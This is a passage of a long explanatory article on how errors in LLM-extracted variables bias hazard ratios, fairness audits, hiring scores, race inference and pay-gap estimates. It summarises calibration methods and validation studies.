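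The vendor's sample must also resemble the researcher's patients. In the first example, 20% of patients had brain metastases. If only 5% of the researcher's patients have them, and the extractor has the same sensitivity and specificity, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Dividing the coefficient by 0.75 would then turn a true hazard ratio of 2 into 1.5. Sondhi also excludes analyses of patients selected by an extracted variable, such as everyone the extractor marked as having metastases. In the example, one in five of those patients doesn't have metastases, and correcting the coefficients leaves them in the group.

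The analysis also assumes that the dates and causes of events are correct, which is reasonable for deaths in a registry but less so for relapses that appear only in doctors' notes. If the extractor misses events at random, the estimate loses precision but isn't biased. If it records an event when a patient's observation has only ended, the false event pulls the hazard ratio towards 1. This is because patients with false events have roughly the average characteristics of the risk set, whereas real events happen more often to high-risk patients.

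Even if all these conditions hold, some error remains. The slopes in B describe the patients at the start of the study, but the correct slopes change as patients die, so no single matrix is right for the whole study. In the first example, the slope is 0.75 at the start. By the time half of the patients without metastases have died, so have three-quarters of those with them. Among the survivors, 67% of the "yes" patients and 2.6% of the "no" patients then have metastases, so the slope has fallen to 0.64.

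Sondhi proves that the leftover error shrinks as extraction improves and as the true effects get smaller. The error depends on the unknown baseline hazard, so nobody can calculate it from the data. Sondhi proposes a diagnostic that compares the error's possible size with the width of the confidence interval. The diagnostic omits an unknown constant, so it can suggest a problem but can't rule one out. A bigger dataset narrows the interval without reducing the leftover error, so the error matters more in datasets with hundreds of thousands of patients.

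The method also assumes that the average true value is a linear function of the extracted values, which the vendor can test on its sample. This assumption holds exactly if all the values follow a joint normal distribution. Yes/no covariates are harder to model because their averages are probabilities, and a linear formula can give values below 0 or above 1. For the second extractor, the formula gives fit patients without a "yes" label a −2% chance of metastases. It gives frail patients with the label an 89% chance, although all of them have metastases. A flexible curve would fit better, but the vendor would have to report many more numbers.

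### Bias and interval coverage in simulations

In each of 500 simulations, Sondhi generated 1,800 patients, with 300 in the vendor's sample and 1,500 in the researcher's. Two covariates were continuous and two were yes/no. A hidden factor, which could represent something like a badly written record, affected the errors in all four. The table gives Sondhi's average coefficients as hazard ratios. The last two columns show how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

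| Covariate | True hazard ratio | Plug-in | Corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, continuous | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 4% | 98% |
| Second, continuous | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 94% | 99% |
| Third, yes/no | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.62 | 4% | 94% |
| Fourth, yes/no | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 50% | 95% |

The plug-in coefficient estimates were 19% too small for the first covariate, about 50% for the third and 35% for the fourth. The estimate for the second had almost no bias, although that covariate was extracted only slightly better than the first.

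That was a coincidence of the simulation's settings. By the formula for B, the second covariate's own slope shrinks its coefficient from −0.40 to −0.33, but the correlation between its errors and the first covariate's adds −0.10, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the first covariate had lowered the hazard instead of raising it, the same extraction errors would have given a second coefficient of about −0.22, little more than half its true value. A researcher therefore can't tell from one covariate's extraction accuracy alone whether its hazard ratio is biased.

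The correction raised the typical error for the second covariate, which didn't need correcting, from 0.031 to 0.048, because B is itself an estimate. The corrected intervals in the table account for the uncertainty in B. Intervals that treated B as exact contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. When Sondhi varied the vendor's sample from 50 to 3,200 patients, the intervals that accounted for this uncertainty contained the true value close to 95% of the time or more, though they were wider than necessary with only 50 patients.

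In a second simulation, Sondhi deliberately violated the linearity assumption. The extractor distorted extreme values and measured them less reliably, while the total error stayed the same. Coverage for the first covariate fell from 96% under mild distortion to 81% under severe distortion, while coverage for the second stayed above 96%. For the two yes/no covariates, coverage was only about 88% even under mild distortion. The corrected estimates still had smaller typical errors than the plug-in estimates in every case, so a researcher with many yes/no covariates should prefer them but not trust the exact width of their intervals.

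To make all this possible, Sondhi asks vendors to report four things:

- the matrix B
- the variances and covariances of what the calibration regressions leave unexplained
- a matrix describing how the extracted covariates vary together in the vendor's sample, which the intervals need
- a single number for the largest remaining uncertainty about the true covariates, for the diagnostic

For a model with ten covariates, B alone has 100 entries. A researcher who uses only some of the covariates needs a different B, because each slope depends on the other covariates in the regression. The researcher can calculate this smaller B from the full B and the third item, which together give the covariances between true and extracted values.

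### What vendors check now

Vendors currently report less than this. Flatiron checks its data with VALID, a framework that Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*. The vendor compares each extracted variable with the values that human experts recorded, typically using F1 scores, and runs automatic checks for impossible or inconsistent entries. It also repeats known analyses on the extracted data to see whether the results match those from human-read or outside data.

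The checks can expose errors that per-variable accuracy misses. For example, Cohen notes that a date wrong by a few days can put a patient's events in the wrong order.

Flatiron has applied VALID to prostate cancer data on 373,524 American patients. Ward, Qian and colleagues presented the results in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset* at a conference in May 2026. The model's F1 score was about 2% below human experts' for the dates of first diagnosis and of metastasis. Median survival for patients who received a common type of hormone-blocking drug was 25.3 months in the extracted data and 24.4 months in the human-read data. For another type of drug, the medians were 15.8 and 15.9 months.

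A British version also compared 13,901 patients with the national cancer registry. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy*, by Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, found one-year survival of 85.4% for stage IV patients, against 84.3% in the registry. One consistency check was how often surgeons had removed the prostate in patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis. This should be rare, and the rate was 0.3%. Flatiron employees carried out both studies, but the registry is an outside standard.

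Sondhi calls VALID the most complete framework of its kind but objects that researchers can't use it to judge how far to trust a hazard ratio. Two extractors can have identical F1 scores and different matrices B. In the brain metastases example, both extractors have 80% precision and 80% sensitivity, and so the same F1 score, but only the second makes frailty look dangerous.

If the dates and group membership are right, the survival curve for a whole group of patients stays the same whatever the extractor writes about their metastases or frailty. A matching curve therefore doesn't show that an adjusted hazard ratio is accurate, because the ratio also depends on how those covariates relate to one another. The two prostate cancer reports don't give any adjusted hazard ratios.

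Cohen acknowledges that small errors could add up across variables and bias a later analysis, but argues that repeating the relevant analyses on human-read data solves the problem. This is a good answer for the analyses the vendor repeats. Sondhi replies that only the vendor has the paired data, so the result doesn't carry over to a different analysis that a customer runs later. A vendor could publish B alongside its VALID results.

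Other researchers check fewer records. Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, extracted data on 2,858 patients with lymphedema, a chronic swelling of the limbs, and reported 98% accuracy against the original notes after checking 25 patients. If the extractor gets a variable right for all 25, its true error rate for that variable could still be as high as 11%. Their checks did show that an early version was right about compressive wraps only 78% of the time, and they fixed the prompt.

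### Matching curves and a spurious risk

In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025), May, Greß and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract survival times from letters about patients with advanced lung cancer and write the analysis code. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written the letters from a table of invented patients, so the researchers knew every true value.

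The survival curves from 160 letters were almost identical to the true ones. A log-rank test, which checks whether two curves differ by more than chance, gave P = 0.99 for survival and P = 0.89 for the time until the cancer progressed. These P values are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the test is designed for two separate groups of patients. Here it compared the same 160 patients with themselves, so only very large errors would have produced a low value.

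Patients with certain tumour mutations went a median of 28 months without progression in the true data and 26 months in the extracted data. For the other patients, the median was 14 months in both datasets. If the hazards were constant, these medians would imply a hazard ratio of 0.50 in the true data and 0.54 in the extracted data, a small shift towards 1.

May and colleagues call their results an upper bound because real records are messier than letters written by a language model. When they added contradictions and gaps to 40 letters, accuracy fell substantially. They fixed almost all of these errors by having the model flag unclear passages for a person to resolve.

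A study of real patients shows how inaccurate a hazard ratio can be. In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) examined 1,026 cancer patients at Northwestern Medicine who received immune checkpoint inhibitors. These drugs remove restraints on the immune system so that it can attack the tumour, but it may also attack healthy organs. The study examined whether this happens more often to patients who already have an autoimmune disease.

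The variables came from diagnosis codes in the patients' records, not from a language model. With these codes, autoimmune disease appeared to raise the risk of immune side effects by about half (hazard ratio 1.53, 95% interval 1.12 to 2.09). With labels from the researchers' own review of all 1,026 patients' charts, the hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), which is no evidence of a higher risk.

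The codes for autoimmune disease matched the charts for 92.2% of patients, but they flagged only 21 of the 80 patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 26.3%) and wrongly flagged 21 others. Labeling every patient as disease-free would have matched the charts equally often, because 946 of the 1,026 patients didn't have the disease. For side effects, the codes were right for only 58.8% of patients and flagged two-thirds of those who had none.

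Random errors would have pulled the hazard ratio towards 1, but it moved from 0.93 to 1.53. Xie and colleagues don't trace the cause, but a plausible explanation is that both variables came from the same kind of codes. Patients who see doctors often, or whose doctors record every diagnosis, are more likely to have codes for both an autoimmune disease and a side effect, whether or not they have either condition.

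Sondhi's correction would make this estimate worse, because the side effects are also misrecorded and the two sets of errors may be linked. Ignoring the other covariates, the slope for autoimmune disease is 0.50 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.44. Dividing the logarithm of 1.53 by 0.44 and exponentiating gives a hazard ratio of about 2.6, even further from 0.93.

Xie and colleagues propose a different correction, a form of prediction-powered inference that combines chart-reviewed patients with the codes for everyone else. When they hid most of the chart labels and applied it, the average estimates stayed close to those from the full review. The method needs patients with both kinds of label, which a vendor's customer doesn't have. It also gains little when the codes are poor. With about 15% of patients fully reviewed, adding the codes for the rest narrowed the interval for autoimmune disease by only 6%.

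## Unequal errors across demographic groups in résumés and patient notes

Sondhi's correction applies one calibration matrix to every patient, so it works only if the extractor is about equally accurate on every patient's notes. Extractors may be less accurate on one group's documents, or a name or a hobby may bias what they write about a person. Even an extractor with neither problem can disadvantage a group because the groups differ on average in what it measures.

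### The same noise for everyone

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove this last point for linear regression. Their proof holds even under conditions that should favour equal treatment: unlimited data, outcomes recorded without error, the same true relation between features and outcome in both groups, and classical error of the same size for everyone.

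Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a skill score that a language model extracts from résumés, and performance equals true skill. Two groups of equal size have average skills of 0 and 1, with a variance of 1 within each group. The extractor adds error with a variance of 0.5 to every score, and the predictor doesn't use group membership as an input.

The variance of true skill across all applicants is 1.25 (1 within the groups plus 0.25 between them), so the reliability ratio is 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.714. The predictor therefore moves every score 28.6% of the way towards the overall average of 0.5. The higher group's true average is 0.5 above the overall average, but its average prediction is only 0.36 above it, so the predictor under-rates this group by 0.14 and over-rates the lower group by the same amount.

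In general, the difference between the two groups' average errors is

(1 − reliability ratio) × true slope × difference between the groups' averages,

which here is 0.286 × 1 × 1. The predictions are right on average across all applicants, and the average squared error is the same in both groups, so an audit that compared only accuracy would find nothing. The predictor favours whichever group has the lower average. If it forecast loan defaults instead, it would overstate the risk of the safer group.

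The errors also depend on group size. If the higher group made up only 14% of applicants, the overall average would be close to the other group's, so the predictor would under-rate the higher group by 0.27 and over-rate the other by only 0.04.

The employer could give the predictor each applicant's group. The predictor would then move each score towards the average of the applicant's own group, which would make the average prediction correct for both groups. The prediction would be two-thirds of the score, plus a third of a point for members of the group with the higher average. But this bonus treats equally skilled people differently. Applicants with a true skill of 0.5 would get an average prediction of 0.67 in the higher group and 0.33 in the other, whereas the predictor without group information would give both an average of 0.5.

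Using the raw score as the prediction avoids both problems, because its errors average zero in each group and it doesn't use group membership. But it is less accurate, raising the average squared error from 0.36 to 0.50.

If the two groups later had the same average skill, the predictor without group information would immediately treat them alike, but the predictor with it would keep adding its bonus of a third of a point. Khani and Liang show that retraining removes the bonus only gradually. After nine new batches of applicants, each as large as the original, about a tenth of it would remain.

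The researchers tested the theory by adding artificial noise to three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary-school students. When the prediction model had no group information, more noise widened the gap between the groups' average errors in every comparison except men and women at law school, whose average features were nearly the same. When it had group information, it put more weight on group membership as the noise increased, wherever the groups' averages differed. Deleting features had similar effects, so an extractor that leaves fields empty can create the same gap. The experiments can't show how large the gap is for a language model, because the researchers chose the noise.

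Khani and Liang point out that neither more data nor a separate model for each group solves the problem. They suggest measuring each feature more than once to estimate the noise. A second run of a language model may repeat the first run's mistakes, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

### When one group's documents are harder to read

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of skill, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The extractor's errors average zero for both groups, but their variance is 0.25 for group A's résumés and 1 for group B's. Group B's résumés might describe foreign qualifications in unfamiliar terms, a vocabulary problem like the one with the word "officer" that caused errors in ICE's tool. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) calls this "implicit variance" because the person making the selection doesn't know that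 one group's scores are noisier.

The employer invites everyone who scores above 1.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.12 in group A and √2 = 1.41 in group B, so the cutoff is 1.34 standard deviations above the average for group A but only 1.06 for group B. If each group has 1,000 applicants, 67 of them have a true skill above 1.5.

| Group | Invited | Invited and truly above 1.5 | Truly above 1.5 but not invited | Average true skill of those invited |
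|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, read accurately | 90 | 50 | 17 | 1.61 |
| B, read less accurately | 144 | 44 | 23 | 1.11 |

The employer invites more applicants from group B but rejects more of its best ones. The employer would also find that the people invited from group B perform worse, and might conclude that group B is less skilled, although the groups are identical.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the general result that a group with noisier scores gets more places whenever the cutoff is above the average. When the cutoff is below the average, that group gets fewer places. If the employer rejected only applicants scoring under −1.5, it would reject 144 from group B and 90 from group A.

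A more careful employer might multiply each score by its group's reliability ratio, 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, to allow for the noise, and invite people whose resulting skill estimate is above 1.5. Members of group A would then need a raw score of 1.88 and members of group B a score of 3. The employer would invite 47 people from group A and 17 from group B, so at least 50 of group B's 67 best applicants would not be invited. With the same extractor, the first rule gives group B 60% more invitations than group A, and the second gives it 64% fewer.

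Comparing the quality of the people selected from each group is therefore a poor way to tell which group's documents the extractor processes more accurately. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that with a fixed threshold, more noise can raise the average quality of those selected while the total loss from mistakes grows. If the employer instead invites a fixed share of applicants, less noise always improves the selection.

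### Accuracy by race and gender in patient notes

Researchers need reference labels for patients in each group to test whether an extractor is less accurate on one group's notes. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025) had such labels for patients with lingering symptoms after Covid-19. In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, they trained two of Meta's open models, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, to find 14 symptoms in clinical notes, and compared them with BioMedICUS, a system based on hand-written rules and a medical dictionary. The table gives F1 scores for symptoms that the patients had.

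| System | Asian | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedICUS | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

All three systems did best on White patients' notes and worst on Asian patients' notes, and all three scored five points lower on Black patients' notes than on White patients'. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that the LLaMA models had trouble with fairness across groups, but the rule-based system shows nearly the same gaps. This suggests that the cause is in the notes, or in the mix of symptoms, more than in the language models.

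The evidence for a real gap is weak, though. The test covered about 150 patients with known race, including roughly 10 Asian and 30 Black patients, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for the groups. The agreement between the three systems adds little, because they all read the same notes, and a few difficult ones could lower all three systems' scores for a group.

A gap of this size would matter when comparing groups because, as with the two parties' health bills, missing more cases in one group than in the other can create a false difference or hide a real one.

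In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026), the same team later trained LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters to find 13 symptoms in patients with an implanted vagus nerve stimulator, which treats epilepsy and depression through a nerve in the neck. The largest model had the same precision, 0.95, for men and women, and performed consistently across racial groups. The smaller models varied more. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients.

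Equal precision means that the symptoms the model reports are equally likely to be correct for men and women, but the model could still miss more symptoms in one group. The racial comparisons rest on very few people. For example, the six surgical patients in the test included one Asian and two Black patients. Thakkar and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they treated every note as independent although each patient contributed 10 to 15 notes. If a patient has 15 notes whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 times what the usual formula gives, so the interval should be 2.3 times as wide.

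The clearest difference in that study was between types of patient. The largest model found every mention of suicidal thoughts in the notes of patients with the stimulator but only 80% in those of surgical patients, while the smallest found 30% and 50%, respectively. Overall accuracy would have hidden both the smallest model's weakness on this symptom and the largest model's drop on surgical patients.

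*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* reports a more definite gap, with models less sensitive to stigmatising language in the records of gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity or expression departs from conventional expectations. The gap remained after the researchers stopped counting misgendering as stigmatising language. Adjusting the models' decision thresholds after training reduced the gap. This takes less computation than retraining, but the hospital must know which patients are gender-expansive.

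Many studies can't test subgroups. For *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the data's controllers feared that patients could be identified, so the researchers received no patient identifiers they could link to the notes and couldn't check whether the extractor worked equally well for different ethnic groups. Other studies have the data but too few patients. The protocol for *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation*, a 50-chart study of injured workers, describes its subgroup figures as only preliminary signals. If a group has 10 charts and the model reads nine correctly, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. A random sample will usually contain few charts from a small group, so auditors have to decide in advance how many to check from each group.

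### A name that changes the wording of a summary

An extractor's output may also depend on a person's apparent demographic group. The usual test changes only the name on a document and compares the results. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) applied this test to a two-stage process in which one model summarises a résumé and a second scores the candidate from the summary.

The researchers built 1,073 fictional résumés from realistic job histories and a US government list of occupational tasks, and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Four models, GPT-4o-mini and smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, wrote nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The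 summaries almost never included the name, so the name could affect the second model only through the summary's wording.

On average, the name made very little difference. Summary length varied by less than one word between groups, the positivity of the language varied by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the factual sentences stayed largely accurate. Differences appeared in the fourth sentence in a minority of cases. To find them, the researchers ran each model twice with the same name and recorded how much the assessments changed. They counted a difference between names as large if it exceeded 95% of these same-name changes. In the three open models, changing the name produced large differences clearly more often than rerunning the model with the same name did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were close.

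In one example, Llama assessed the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names. It mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. The table uses Gemma's summaries, which varied most. A decision flips if two names on the same résumé get scores on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6. For example, if three of the eight names pass, 15 of the 28 possible pairs flip.

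| Text that the judge read | Scores differ by 2 points or more (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) | Pairs that flip (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, that pattern largely disappeared, but changing the name affected individual candidates' scores much more. An audit of group averages would have missed this inconsistency.

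Scores based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé, so the three factual sentences offset most, but not all, of the fourth sentence's influence. Among the 10% of cases where the assessments differed most, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart with the whole summary, compared with 7.2% with the résumé.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the name. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with a large difference between names also had a large difference between two runs with the *same* name. If the two differences were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. So for most of the affected applicants, the résumé and job already produced unstable summaries, and changing the name made them less stable. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could run each résumé twice and have a person review the applicants whose summaries change a lot. This would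 find about three-quarters of the high-risk cases without requiring the employer to know anyone's race or gender.

Even variation that favours no group acts like noise in the feature when a predictor is trained on it. By Khani and Liang's result, if the groups' true averages differ, the predictor will then under-rate one group and over-rate the other.

The applicants, judges and hiring decisions in this study were all artificial, and the models date from 2024. Nghiem and colleagues think real résumés might produce larger effects, because they also differ in style.

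Staffing companies more often have a model turn a résumé into structured fields than into a short assessment. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested that arrangement in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model structured each résumé, and a second model scored how closely the result matched the job description. The researchers created 100 fictional candidates for five jobs and added signals of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability to copies of their résumés.

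For every signal, changes in score and the share of candidates who remained on the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerance. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results: how far candidates moved up or down, and whether the best ones were near the top. One of these results came from the neutral version, which carried no demographic signal, so bias can't explain it and at least part of the change in ranking was ordinary instability.

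### Hobbies, languages and direct verdicts

A résumé without a name can still suggest the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, which the researchers chose to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list Malay as a language and volunteering at a mosque.

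When asked to guess, models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. Removing all the clues lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.97 to 0.13, and adding back only the languages restored it. Models inferred gender from the other clues combined, with activities contributing most. A predictor that is not given group information may therefore still have it if the extractor passes on these details.

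The 18 models in this study judged the résumés directly, with no extraction step. In one test, they chose between two versions of the same résumé, one with demographic clues and one without. In the other, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged about 6 percentage points in both tests. Chinese men generally did best, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest.

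All 41 résumés for each job in the scoring test were equally qualified, so they should have tied for the top score, but the average group reached it in only about 30% of jobs. This was a larger problem than the gap between groups. Asking the models to explain their answers slightly increased the average gap, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the first test, although some models improved.

An employer might also reasonably value a hobby that signals relevant skills, such as a robotics club. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. They also ran a test in which only the stated languages differed. The version with a Chinese language won most often in all four models, although none of the jobs required one.

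The bias in direct verdicts can also change direction from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of identical profiles with typically Black and typically White names and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The later models also mostly favoured women. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

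In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions that differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words. Every model, including GPT-4o-mini, gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Men's versions used words such as "decisive" and women's versions words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptive words, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some cases. In those cases, they explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest.

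These experiments measure a whole decision at once. If a model answers "no", an auditor has no extracted value to compare with the résumé and can't tell whether the model misread a qualification or showed a preference. With an extraction step, a hand-checked sample can show whether the fields are wrong more often for one group, and swapping only the fields can show how they affect the score. Extraction doesn't make the outcome fair, because a model that reads the whole résumé may still let a hobby influence a field such as "leadership experience", though a field such as "years of employment" leaves much less room for this.

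### Race and gender inferred from names

All such checks require knowing each person's group. Hospitals often record race and gender, but employers and researchers frequently have only names, and some now use a language model to infer race and gender. Group membership is then another extracted feature with its own errors.

Errors in inferring race can hide a disparity. US employment law treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as suspect. Suppose a résumé screen invites 30% of White applicants and 23% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.77. An auditor infers race from names, and the label is correct for 90% of those labelled Black and 80% of those labelled White. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the invitations, the auditor measures rates of 23.7% for the group labelled Black and 28.6% for the group labelled White. The measured ratio is 0.83, which is above the four-fifths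 threshold.

Language models add another problem because they often decline to answer. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had models and traditional tools infer the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool. But it labelled only half of the voters in the four main groups. For the rest, it refused, answered "Unknown" or gave a category outside the four.

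Its high accuracy came partly from skipping difficult names. Pyethnicity, a small program trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time on the voters that both tools labelled. When it labelled only the half it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time.

Haiku refused to label 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters, but only 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Its labels implied that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true share was 25%. The refusal rate also depended on the wording of the request, and one version led to refusals for 99% of the names.

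Pipal and colleagues linked the labels to the voters' age and party to see how these errors affect an estimated disparity. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, and White voters were on average 4.3 years older.

| How the researchers assigned race | Gap in Democratic registration | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
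| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 points | 5.7 years |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity filling the gaps | 26.7 points | 4.2 years |
| BIRDiE, using surname and county | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Wrong labels shrink the registration gap for every tool that assigns each voter one race, as they did in the night-shift example. The age gap with Haiku is too large because it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. The Black voters it labeled "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out makes Black voters as a group look younger than they are.

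Because the true race of every voter is known, the researchers could split the error exactly into two parts:

total error = (estimate from the tool's labels − estimate from true race among the labelled voters) + (estimate from true race among the labelled voters − true value)

The first bracket is the effect of wrong labels, and the second is the effect of missing ones. Missing labels account for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years in Haiku's age gap. Reweighting the labelled voters to match each race's share of the population can't fix this part of the error, because voters without labels differ from labelled voters of the same race.

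Letting an extractor leave a field blank is better than forcing a default, as the VA's contract tool did, but an analyst can't just drop the blanks. Filling Haiku's gaps with pyethnicity's labels nearly removed the error in the estimated age gap. It also made the estimate of the registration gap worse, moving it from 33.8 points to 26.7, because the added labels were less accurate.

BIRDiE came closest on party registration. It starts from the probability that a voter is of each race, given their surname and place of residence. It then estimates race and the outcome together, so a voter's party also informs the estimate of their race. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome is unrelated to the name. For age, its estimate was not clearly better than that of Haiku and pyethnicity combined. BIRDiE also depends on good starting probabilities. When these came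 from surnames alone, the versions that allowed counties to differ understated the registration gap by 9 to 12 points.

No comparable method has been validated for gender or for names from outside the United States, where coverage can be even lower. Among 10,000 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, many of which both men and women use, Haiku assigned a gender to 8.2% and Gemini to 28.4%. Genderize.io, a service based on name frequencies, labelled 79.3%, but its labels matched the name's more common gender 70.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for Haiku and 87.7% for Gemini. On the names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, the two were equally accurate.

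## Correcting results with a hand-checked sample of job postings

In Farahat's study of remote work, a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings so that a regression could compare the pay of remote and on-site jobs. Employers had marked 4,787 of the postings (13.4%) as remote in a separate field. The model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, failed to label 55% of these as remote. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of these misses (250 × 13.4% × 55%). The more common check is to read only postings that the model labelled remote. About 95% of those labels were right, but such a sample would contain no misses.

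Nearly all the bias came from remote jobs that the model missed. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar on-site jobs with the model's labels, and about 16% more with the employers' labels (percentages converted from logarithms). When Farahat removed only the false alarms, the estimate was 8%, and when only the misses were removed, it was 16.5%. Replacing the misses with the same number chosen at random within each group of postings gave 13.7%. So about two-thirds of the bias came from which postings the model missed, and one-third from how many it missed.

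### An audit of flagged and unflagged postings

Farahat audited 650 postings, some that the model had flagged as remote and some that it hadn't. Farahat first estimated how likely the model was to flag each posting, based on industry, experience level and type of employment, and sorted the postings by this likelihood into ten equal groups, or *cells*. The first 350 readings showed where the errors were. Most of the later readings came from cells that were large or whose errors affected the pay gap most.

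A first round can find no errors in a group because it covers too few postings. For such groups, Farahat sets the error rate at 3 divided by the number of postings read, which is roughly the upper end of a 95% interval. The early readings found no remote jobs among the 28,500 unflagged postings that contain no keyword for remote work, but each posting read represented about 300, and a rate of 3.3% was still possible. After 336 readings without a remote job, the limit fell to 0.9%.

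Two readers, a person and a language model, judged each posting separately and quoted the phrase that decided it. Neither saw the salary or the first model's label. Farahat had left the salary visible in the first 200 readings, and the person was more likely to call well-paid jobs remote. The link between pay and "remote" was about three times as steep as when the same person reread the postings without the salary. With 200 postings this is only suggestive, but a reader influenced by pay would make the reference labels depend on the outcome. The first method of hiding the salary, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay, also removed the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings, because some sentences contained both. Deleting only the amounts solved this.

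The correction then works cell by cell. The cell that the model flags most often has 710 flagged and 2,852 unflagged postings. Suppose the readers check 50 of each and find 46 remote jobs among the flagged and 13 among the unflagged. The estimated number of remote jobs is

710 × 46/50 + 2,852 × 13/50 = 653 + 742 = 1,395,

which is close to the 1,403 that the employers marked. The same weighting of salaries gives the average pay of remote and on-site jobs in the cell. The misses don't have to be random, because each missed posting that the readers find enters the calculation with its own salary.

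After the correction, the estimated pay gap was about 15%, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 21%. That interval includes the uncorrected estimate of 9%, so the better evidence for the correction is that 15% is close to the employers' figure of 16%, which the correction didn't use.

### Whose pay gap the estimate describes

By the employers' labels, remote jobs pay 52% more than on-site jobs in the cell where remote work is rarest, and 5% more in the cell where it is most common. This is partly because the remote and on-site jobs are different kinds of work. In retail, for example, the remote jobs are in head offices and the on-site jobs are in shops.

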